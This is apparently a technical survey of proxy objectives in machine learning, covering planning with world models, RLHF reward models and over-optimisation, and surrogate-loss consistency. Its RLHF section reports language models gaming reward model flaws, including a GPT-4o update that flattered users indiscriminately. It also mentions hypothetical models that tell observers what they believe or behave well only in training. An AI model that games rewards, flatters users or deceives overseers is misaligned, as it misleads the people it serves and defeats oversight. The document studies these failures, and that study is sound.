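Among planning methods that use world models, differentiable planning is the most similar to training a route finder on its decision loss. It removes the separate surrogate, but Lambert and colleagues noted in 2020 that such methods had proved hard to scale to complex systems.

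Eysenbach and colleagues developed a control-as-inference method in which the agent earns extra reward for staying where the model's predictions are hard to tell from real experience. This discourages the agent from exploiting the model's errors. According to Wei and colleagues, the method did well on a range of simulated robot tasks, and its value estimates did not grow out of control. But the method also biases the model towards transitions that lead to high rewards. This can speed up learning, but the model no longer describes the world neutrally.

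### Models that predict values

The *value* of a state, *V*(*s*), is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards. Suppose the true next state is *s*′ and the model predicts *ŝ*. A value-equivalent model tries to minimise

(*V*(*s*′) − E[*V*(*ŝ*)])²

A world model trained to predict values has no loss if it gets the background of a scene completely wrong but predicts a state with the right value. DeepMind's MuZero, the best-known system of this type, trains its model to predict rewards and values and uses it to search through possible moves. It plays Go, chess and shogi at least as well as its predecessor AlphaZero, whose developers programmed in the rules.

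A model trained this way is less useful for other tasks, because details that don't affect the value in one task may be essential in another. Researchers can require the model to match values for many policies and many value functions. As they add more, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. The agent also has to learn to estimate the values, and bad estimates early on can make training unstable.

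The benefit of a value-based loss depends on the model's capacity. In one comparison that Wei and colleagues describe, it led to results similar to those from ordinary likelihood when the networks were large, but better results when the model had fewer layers or when the researchers added distracting information to the state. A large model has room to learn irrelevant details along with the relevant ones, but in a small model, learning the irrelevant details leaves less room for the relevant ones. Tighter capacity limits can therefore make this part of the mismatch worse, as with the straight-line cost model in route finding.

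### Penalties for uncertainty

To prevent exploitation, a builder can subtract a penalty from the predicted return of any plan that leads to unfamiliar states. A penalty of 30 would lower model Y's prediction for plan D from 90 to 60, and the agent would choose plan C.

The penalty also makes the agent miss some good opportunities. If plan D's true return were 95, the same penalty would still keep the agent from choosing it. The penalty works only if the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. To estimate this uncertainty, builders often train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ, but the models may all make the same wrong prediction.

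This caution makes most sense in *offline* learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. Some offline methods build the caution into the model by training it to predict well on the data and to predict low values elsewhere.

### Short horizons

Small errors accumulate when a model predicts many steps ahead. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and the system magnifies existing errors by 10% at every step. The total error is about 0.06 after 5 steps and nearly 1 after 25 steps, almost 100 times the one-step error.

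A planner that looks only a few steps ahead avoids most of this. Lambert and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2015 that gives another reason to use short horizons with an approximate model. A shorter horizon reduces the number of different policies the planner can produce. This controls the capacity of the second stage, much like limiting a hyperparameter search.

A planner cannot account for rewards beyond its horizon. According to *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), plans made with a world model are reliable only if the predicted sequence of states ends near the target. A distant goal therefore requires either a longer horizon, which brings larger errors, or other guidance, such as intermediate targets or a learned estimate of the value at the horizon.

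### Collecting data where the planner goes

If the agent can act in the real world, it can correct the model's overestimate by trying the plan. After the agent had followed plan D a few times and got a return of 20, model Y would learn to predict a low return for it. Most model-based methods cycle through acting, retraining the model and planning.

A standard bound shows why new data are necessary. Let *r* be the largest reward available in one step, and let γ, a number below 1, be the *discount*, so that a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γ^*t* of its size. As Wei and colleagues state it, the gap between a policy's predicted and real return is at most

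√2 γ*r* / (1 − γ)² × (√ε_m + 2√ε_π)

Here ε_m is the model's average error on the data, and ε_π is how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data, both measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Better predictions on the existing data reduce only ε_m. To keep ε_π small, the agent must either stay close to its old behaviour or collect data with its new behaviour.

The bound is too loose to be much use in practice. With γ = 0.99 and *r* = 1, no return can exceed 100, but the factor in front of the brackets is about 14,000. Even if the policy doesn't change, ε_m has to be below about one in two million for the bound to guarantee a gap of less than 10.

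Real trials take time and can be dangerous, and the data they produce are concentrated around one task. Lambert and colleagues took cartpole models that had learned to keep the cart at one position and tested them on other positions. Performance fell as the new target moved further away. Old data can also be a problem. One study in the survey by Wei and colleagues found that a model trained equally on all past data made larger errors on the most recent data, which are the most relevant to the current policy. One remedy is to give more weight to data from similar policies.

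### Do better world models give better control?

Some recent world models are large video generators that show what a robot would see after an action. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them as planning aids. In one task, an agent had to identify an object that was partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle, and could move around for a better view. A vision-language model alone succeeded 50.3% of the time. Adding imagined views from Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator, raised this to 58.3%, and training the generator further on actions and their results raised it to 62.6%.

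The same further training brought a much smaller generator, with 1.5 billion parameters, to 61.0%. Visual quality was a poor guide to success, and how closely the predicted view matched the real view after a given action was a better one. Prediction accuracy therefore mattered as long as the measure tested the consequences of actions rather than the general look of the video.

More search also helped the smaller generator, whose success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when the number of imagined futures per episode increased from about 3 to 11. Planners for simulated robots often consider hundreds of plans at a time, so this result does not rule out exploitation in larger searches. In robot manipulation, the best generator raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, a difference of four episodes out of 200.

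*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models by combining 16 measures of video quality. The score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos but at only 0.360 with success in planning robot actions. The second figure is uncertain because only six models were tested as planners. The paper also used two models in place of a simulator to test robot policies. The policies consistently had higher success rates in both models than in the simulator, and a planner can exploit this kind of overestimate.

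Even success in a simulator is only a proxy for success in reality. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports that success in one of its simulators was only weakly related to success on a real robot, where several systems almost always failed.

Studies of model size have mixed results. In *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025), larger models predicted video better and at first improved robot control too. Doubling the model from 50 million to 100 million parameters improved the predictions again, but the robot's success rate stayed at 91.0%. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found that larger models, longer training and more data all improved prediction. For robot planning, longer training helped, more data made no clear difference, and model size mattered mainly for one of the two versions tested. By contrast, Wei and colleagues describe a system trained to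 predict values and rewards as well as future states. Its returns across 80 tasks rose substantially with model size.

To test capacity control directly, Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained models of seven sizes, from about 6 million to 300 million parameters, on 100,000 recorded steps for each of 26 Atari games. Validation loss kept improving with size in twelve games and levelled off early in six. In another six, the larger models overfitted and did worse. The remaining two showed double descent.

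Kim then trained policies inside models of different sizes for four of the games. In three games, the size with the lower validation loss gave significantly better policies, and in two of those it was the smaller size. In the fourth game, size made little difference to either measure. Validation loss was a good guide to policy quality here, unlike in the block-pushing experiment. One likely reason is that the data came from a skilled player with some random actions mixed in, which made up less than 20% of the actions after the first tenth of the recording. The validation set therefore contained many of the states that a good policy would visit, along with some of the mistakes it might make.

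Training one model on all 26 games also prevented the overfitting. Once the shared model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger never raised the validation loss on any game. However, a model of the same size trained on a single game predicted that game better than the shared model did.

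## Reward models and the language models trained on them

Developers use a *reward model* to train a chatbot without asking people to judge every answer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers first fit it to comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, then train a language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

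The reward model is the first stage, and its usual surrogate measure is *accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. The primary measure is the quality of the final language model. A reward model with higher accuracy can produce a worse language model because accuracy doesn't measure how clearly the reward model separates good answers from bad ones. It can also happen because training the language model, like planning with a world model, involves a search for high scores, which may find them where the reward model is wrong.

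### Fitting rewards to comparisons

Each training example has a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(*y*₊ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₋) − *r*(*x*, *y*₊)))

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability:

ℓ = ln(1 + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₋) − *r*(*x*, *y*₊)))

If the preferred answer scores 2 points more than the other, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores only 0.1 more, the chance is 52% and the loss is 0.64. Both cases count as correct in the accuracy score.

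In the second stage, developers adjust the language model π to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − λ KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the language model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far π has drifted from π₀, and λ sets the price of drifting. The penalty helps the model keep its earlier abilities. It also discourages answers very different from those in the comparisons, where the reward model is less reliable.

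*Best-of-n sampling* is a simpler way to use a reward model. The language model writes *n* answers, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This involves no further training, but it still shifts the distribution of answers, by a divergence of about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 answers.

### Why a correct ranking can teach slowly

Suppose a language model chooses among a few possible answers to one prompt, and training can adjust a separate number θ_y for each answer, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ_y). Leaving out the drift penalty, the gradient of the expected reward is

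∂E[*r*] / ∂θ_y = π(*y*) (*r*(*y*) − *r̄*)

where *r̄* is the average reward of the model's current answers. Training therefore raises an answer in proportion to its current probability and to how far its reward is above average. The invented example below compares two reward models.

| Answer | Current probability | Reward from X | Gradient with X | Reward from Y | Gradient with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
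| Poor | 50% | 0.50 | −0.0030 | 0.10 | −0.025 |
| Fair | 40% | 0.51 | 0.0016 | 0.00 | −0.060 |
| Good | 10% | 0.52 | 0.0014 | 1.00 | 0.085 |

X ranks all three pairs correctly. Y wrongly puts the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 67%. But training on Y raises the probability of the good answer about 60 times as fast as training on X.

The squared length of the whole gradient is the sum of π(*y*)²(*r*(*y*) − *r̄*)². Since π(*y*)² is never more than π(*y*), this sum is at most the *reward variance*. When that variance is tiny, the gradient is tiny too, however well the reward model ranks the responses.

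Multiplying X's rewards by 50 would solve the problem in this example. But putting all reward models on a common scale is not always enough, because a reward model's range may come mostly from answers that the language model hardly ever gives. If X gave gibberish a reward of −10, its rewards would be widely spread overall but still almost equal for the three answers that matter. Reward variance therefore depends on the language model as well as the reward model.

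Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that gradient-based training cannot recover quickly from such a start. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. This holds for both the true reward and the reward used in training.

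They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model gives a single good answer a much higher reward than all the others and ranks the rest badly. Like the example above, this second proof assumes that every answer has its own adjustable number. Both proofs assume exact gradients, which developers can only estimate from samples.

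### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing high-quality reward model in place of human judges to define the true reward and label comparisons between answers. They then trained five other reward models on those comparisons. The five differed in how many of their training prompts had answers generated by Pythia rather than taken from the data set.

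A sixth reward model kept the true reward's order of answers but shrank the gaps between them. It therefore had perfect accuracy and low variance. All the rewards were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
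| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Over six passes through the prompts, the perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. For roughly the first two passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true reward.

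After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the data set's answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a general rule.

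Overfitting does not explain the result, because variance, accuracy and the final rewards were nearly the same on test prompts as on training prompts. Anyone who selected the reward model by validation accuracy would have picked the perfectly accurate one and got a worse language model within the training budget.

Accuracy matters more with a larger training budget. When training continued for long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner with an imperfect reward model and sometimes fell. Language models trained with accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less drift. In best-of-*n* sampling, the size of the gaps between scores makes no difference, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

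A second experiment used four publicly available reward models and several language models. The best reward model depended on the language model. For every language model, the reward used in training rose the most with the highest-variance reward model, but that reward model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

### When a wrong reward helps

The gradient formula also shows how some errors can speed up learning. Suppose a language model gives an excellent answer 0.1% of the time and a mediocre one 30% of the time. Their true rewards are 1 and 0.6, and all other answers are worth 0, so the average reward is 0.181. The gradient is 0.3 × 0.419 = 0.126 for the mediocre answer but only 0.001 × 0.819 = 0.0008 for the excellent one, so training with the true reward mainly reinforces the mediocre answer. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the excellent answer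 is the only one with a positive gradient.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that mediocre answers can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time in this way. They also found that some errors make little difference, such as a wrong reward for an answer that the language model almost never writes. For similar reasons, giving partial credit for partly correct answers can slow training if the model is much more likely to write them than fully correct ones.

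They used these results to design versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These versions usually predicted the trained language model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Does accuracy predict a better language model?

The claim that moderately accurate reward models work best comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness, and the researchers saved versions of each reward model at different points in its training. For all three qualities, the best language models were those trained with reward models of intermediate accuracy.

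Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models may lead to overfitting. But they measured accuracy on test data, so ordinary overfitting in the reward models would have lowered it. The reward models that judged the final answers were also barely more accurate (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%) than the best reward models under test (69%, 77% and 70%), so the judges' scores may not show which language model is best. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that there is an ideal level of accuracy.

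Other studies have found accuracy useful. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the true judge and measured how well the others worked as substitutes. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-*n* sampling and at 0.64 with those of reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality.

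The most informative test comparisons were between middling and bad answers for best-of-*n* sampling, and between very good and middling answers for reinforcement learning, probably because reinforcement learning pushes the language model further towards answers with high rewards. Testing more answers per prompt also made accuracy a better guide, even with the same total number of labels.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports perhaps the strongest result in favour of accuracy. The researchers used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the results without knowing which model was which. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these votes, and the benchmark as a whole reached a correlation of 0.77. The size of the reward model predicted the votes poorly.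 The language model trained with the 340-billion-parameter reward model scored lowest of the nine, while one trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model came second.

The training method probably favoured accuracy as a metric in this experiment. Frick and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. The reward models only ranked the answers to form those pairs, so a correct ranking would have produced the same training data whether the gaps between scores were tiny or large.

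Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, were negatively correlated with the votes for the same nine reward models. These nine were already among the best on RewardBench, so its scores may still be useful for distinguishing good reward models from bad ones.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested a newer benchmark on both uses of reward models. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of choosing the best of 16 answers. In 17 reinforcement learning runs, poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good language models.

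Some high-scoring reward models also failed when their base model came from a different line of development from the language model they were training. Results were worse, too, when the two stages used different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of downloading the model itself. Their advice fits the finding that different language models need different reward models.

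Newer benchmarks are designed to measure more than the final choice. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that explain their judgments in writing, and compares ordinary accuracy with a score that also checks the explanations. On one benchmark, accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained language models, while the stricter score correlated at 0.95. But the reward models' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that even a useful measure might have shown little correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, also reports a higher correlation with the results of both best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning than other benchmarks have.

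Accuracy is therefore good for rejecting bad reward models and for choosing one for best-of-*n* sampling. It is much less reliable for choosing among good reward models for reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss has a similar limitation when developers use it to compare models of the same size.

### The curves of over-optimisation

Training a language model with a reward model can improve it at first but make it worse if training continues for too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first detailed measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series.

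The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. They held out 10% for validation and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, they tracked both the smaller model's reward and the large model's "gold" reward.

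The smaller model's reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the gain fades. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

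Here are two invented reward models used for best-of-*n* sampling, both with α = 1:

| Distance from starting model, *d* | Gold reward if β = 0.2 | Gold reward if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.50 (peak) |

The two look similar at first, but at a distance of 5 the first has lost its entire gain while the second is at its best. For best-of-*n* sampling, a distance of 2.5 corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers.

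Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formulas describe the curves but don't explain them. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there would be infinite.

Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise would not produce a peak, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores at any length. The language model then writes answers far longer than any in the comparisons, and at those lengths adding more no longer helps.

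### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models trained on the same 90,000 comparisons had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Limiting the reward models' capacity more tightly would therefore have made over-optimisation worse. This is consistent with the usual advice on capacity control, since there were evidently enough comparisons to support the larger models.

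More data also helped, although the effect fit a formula less neatly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but going through the same data four times instead of once did not.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are about equally robust, whatever their size and training data. Validation loss may therefore be a reasonable way to choose a reward model in this setting, but it cannot show when to stop training the language model.

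A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and so had less to gain, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. The gap between the predicted and the gold reward was also almost the same.

### What the drift penalty did

Most of these runs had no drift penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the language model scored higher on the smaller reward model at any given distance, but its gold reward was no higher. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

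If the penalty works like early stopping, developers still need to know where to stop. The training reward cannot tell them, because it is still rising when the gold reward peaks. They need fresh human judgments or another test of quality that the language model is not training on. (How well a drift penalty can work in theory depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors.)

A divergence limit does not transfer from one method to another. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement. Some changes to a language model increase divergence without affecting its rewards, and a small, targeted change can greatly affect its behaviour.

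### Over-optimisation on newer models

Later research has found the same problem in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Smaller language models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

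Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers.

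This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons *M*, roughly in line with √(ln *M*). For the smallest reward model, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M*. A formula based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that model. The pattern was similar when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

Their explanation treats the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A divergence of *K* allows the system to choose from roughly e^*K* answers. But *M* comparisons contain information on at most 2*M* answers, of which only a fraction *p* are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true reward is therefore at most

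σ √(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

If *p* is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons, the second term in the brackets is 7.6 and the limit is 3.9σ. A divergence above about 7.6 can't raise this limit. With a million comparisons, the second term is 9.9 and the limit is 4.4σ, so ten times the data raises the limit by only 14%.

Under this rule, a developer could let the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The rule is a rough guide, since *p* is hard to measure. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-*n* sampling and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, and both the judge and its preferences were artificial.

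Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run of total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model in each, would add β*d* ln *k* to the final gold reward. The calculation assumes α and β stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small language model and 1,000 new comparisons per round. Over-optimisation decreased but did not disappear, and for most versions of the method the gains became small after the third round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. A language model that had already over-optimised often failed to recover when a later round started from it.

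Language models can exploit quite simple errors in reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model exploited this.

In a more serious case, OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then a widely used chatbot model, agree with almost anything users said. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update three days later.

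According to Lambert, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. Offline tests looked good, and users in a trial preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured excessive agreement.

### Is regularisation a general remedy?

In an online discussion of the paper by Gao and colleagues, one reader noted that overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law. The reader asked whether regularisation, which reduces overfitting, is therefore also the general solution to Goodhart's law.

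The reader pointed out that RLHF uses one proxy on top of another. A reward model learns from one data set, a language model trains against it on a second, and people then use the language model on new prompts. A simpler reward model would have fewer peculiarities for the language model to exploit, so the reader suggested regularising the reward model more strongly than would be best for predicting the comparisons it learns from.

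The reply agreed that regularisation probably helps a lot, but counted three gaps instead of two:

- The reward model and the language model are less reliable on inputs unlike their training data.
- The reward model does not fit the comparisons perfectly.
- The comparisons do not perfectly express what people want, because people sometimes choose an answer that only looks good to them.

Regularisation favours the simplest rule that fits the data reasonably well. The main objection in the reply was that this fails when the simplest rule is a bad one or the data are flawed.

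Suppose the longer answer is the better one in 90% of comparisons. The rule "prefer the longer answer" is then simple and 90% accurate, while a more complicated rule that checks the facts might be 95% accurate. With a strong enough penalty on complexity, the reward model will learn the length rule, and the language model trained on it will learn to write long answers. Held-out comparisons would show only a 5-point loss of accuracy, because length and quality are correlated there too.

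Suppose raters prefer flattery to an honest correction in 60% of the comparisons that offer both. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly will score flattery higher, even with unlimited data and no overfitting. A simpler model may well do the same, since flattery is easier to recognise than truth. The remedy is to change what the raters see or how they judge it.

The reply gave two more worrying examples from research on AI safety. A model trained to report facts might learn to report whatever a human observer would believe, which fits the training data equally well whenever the observer is right. A model might also behave well in training only because doing so serves some other goal.

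Experiments give the reader's proposal limited support. Weight decay stronger than the setting with the best validation score did help language models in fine-tuning. For reward models, the results on size point the other way, since larger reward models were more robust in the GPT-3 experiments and smaller language models relied more on length in the later experiments. Those experiments varied model size rather than a penalty on the reward model's weights, so they do not test the proposal directly.

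## What capacity control can and cannot guarantee

Capacity control brings a model's surrogate risk as close to the minimum as the data allow. A builder also needs a result showing that low surrogate risk implies low primary risk before concluding anything about the pipeline. Such a result exists for classification and is called *surrogate consistency*.

### From surrogate loss to wrong answers

A classifier gives each case a score *f*(*x*) and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The primary risk R(*f*) is the share of wrong answers. It provides no gradient, so builders train on a smoother loss that compares the score with the true label *y*. Two common choices are the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − *y f*(*x*)), and the squared loss, (1 − *y f*(*x*))².

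Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved the central theorem in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006). For every function *f* and every distribution of the data,

ψ(R(*f*) − R*) ≤ S(*f*) − S*

S(*f*) is the average surrogate loss, and R* and S* are the lowest values of R and S that any function at all could reach. The function ψ depends only on the loss, with ψ(*u*) = *u* for the hinge loss and ψ(*u*) = *u*² for the squared loss. For a convex loss, ψ(*u*) is positive for every positive *u* if and only if the loss has a downward slope at a score of zero. When it does, driving the excess surrogate loss to zero also drives the excess error to zero.

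To prove this for the squared loss, let μ(*x*) be the average label of cases with features *x*. The excess surrogate loss is the average of (*f* − μ)². Where *f* and μ have opposite signs, the classifier's error rate exceeds the minimum by |μ|, and |*f* − μ| is at least |μ|. The excess error is therefore at most the average of |*f* − μ|, which is at most the square root of the excess surrogate loss. If the excess loss is 0.04, the extra error is at most 20 percentage points, and if it is 0.01, at most 10.

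This bound, like the one on decision loss in route finding, is an upper limit, so it cannot rank two imperfect models. It also compares the surrogate loss with the lowest loss that any function could achieve, while someone training a model searches only one class of functions.

### A class too narrow for the guarantee

Suppose a single feature *x* takes three values. In 45% of cases *x* is 1 and the label is +1, in another 45% *x* is −1 and the label is −1, and in the remaining 10% *x* is 10 and the label is −1. A builder with unlimited data fits the model *f*(*x*) = *ax* by minimizing hinge loss. Any positive *a* classifies 90% of cases correctly.

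Training does not choose a positive *a*. For values of *a* between −0.1 and 1, the average loss is

0.9(1 − *a*) + 0.1(1 + 10*a*) = 1 + 0.1*a*

so training lowers *a* all the way to −0.1, where the loss is 0.99. That model answers wrongly in 90% of cases. The rare cases at *x* = 10 have ten times the leverage of the others, and the only way this class can accommodate them is to reverse every other answer.

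A class of straight lines with an intercept does somewhat better. The line with the lowest hinge loss, 0.90, always predicts −1 and is wrong 45% of the time, although the class still contains a line that is wrong only 10% of the time. A quadratic can match all three labels, which brings both the hinge loss and the error rate to zero.

The theorem holds in all three classes. S* is zero here, so for the first model the theorem only limits the excess error to at most 99%, which is too loose to be useful. A narrow class has little estimation error, but its approximation error stays in the bound however much data the builder collects. With a few noisy records, the narrow class might still have the lowest validated loss and so the best guarantee. If the builder widens the class as data accumulate, so that both errors shrink to zero, a consistent loss leads to the best possible classifier.

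*Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) describes later work on *ℋ-consistency*, which seeks guarantees for a particular class ℋ instead of for all functions. In the example, no model in the class has a lower hinge loss than the one with *a* = −0.1, yet its error rate is 80 percentage points higher than that of the most accurate model in the class. A bound that covers this case needs an extra term to account for the narrowness of the class.

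### Regret that does not transfer

Pu and colleagues study how much a good result on one evaluation score guarantees about another. A model's *regret* on a score is how far it falls short of the best possible model. The *regret transfer function* from score A to score B is

Ψ(ε) = the largest regret on B of any model whose regret on A is at most ε

If Ψ(0) is above zero, even a perfect result on A leaves room for a poor result on B.

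A model can be as accurate as possible and still rank items incorrectly. Suppose a viewer has a 90% chance of liking one film and a 60% chance of liking another. A model that scores them 0.6 and 0.9, respectively, correctly predicts that the viewer will probably like both, so it has no regret on accuracy. But it puts them in the wrong order, and measuring its accuracy on more data would never reveal the mistake.

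Two ranking scores can also disagree, even when the same order is best for both. The c-statistic, or AUC, gives every pair of items equal weight. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) gives a relevant item at rank *r* a credit of 1/log₂(1 + *r*), so the top of the list matters most, and then divides the total credit by the highest total possible.

If a model ranks the only relevant item second in a list of 1,000, it gets one of 999 pairs wrong, so its AUC regret is 1/999, or about 0.001. Its NDCG regret is 1 − 1/log₂3, or about 0.37. AUC regret on such a list is never more than about 1.1 times NDCG regret, so a builder who validates on NDCG gets a good AUC too, but validating on AUC may still leave the wrong item on top. The factor needed to bound NDCG regret by AUC regret grows in proportion to the length of the list.

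Pu and colleagues warn that such extreme lists are a poor guide to ordinary training, where the numbers of relevant and irrelevant items stay fixed. In their test on a public set of film ratings, a model trained on pairs had a higher AUC than one trained on whole lists (0.9212 against 0.9207) but a lower NDCG over the top ten films (0.235 against 0.243). The direction agrees with the theory, but a difference of 0.0005 in AUC could easily be noise.

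### A shortlist built on the wrong score

Large recommender systems cannot score every item in detail, so a first stage, the *candidate generator*, draws up a shortlist and a *ranker* chooses from it. Engineers often judge generators by a retrieval score, such as how many of the items a user later chose appear on the shortlist.

Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, works out what the first stage should maximise instead. If *q*(*x*, *a*, *i*) is the expected reward from showing item *i* off shortlist *a* to user *x*, the value of the shortlist is

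*m**(*x*, *a*) = the highest *q*(*x*, *a*, *i*) among the items on *a*

A first stage that picks the shortlist with the highest *m** is optimal, provided the ranker then picks the best item on it.

Suppose the first stage follows some other score *g*, and *g* does not rank shortlist *b* first. Chapagain proves that there is then a recommendation problem in which every optimal system chooses *b*, and the system that follows *g* falls short of the optimum by the full range of possible rewards. This happens, for example, when every item on the shortlists that *g* prefers is worth nothing and *b* contains one item worth the maximum. The ranker cannot choose that item because the first stage never passes it on.

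The proof involves no sampling. The first stage has exact access to *g*, so capacity control has no estimation error to remove. A more flexible first stage would not help either, since it would only approximate *g* more closely.

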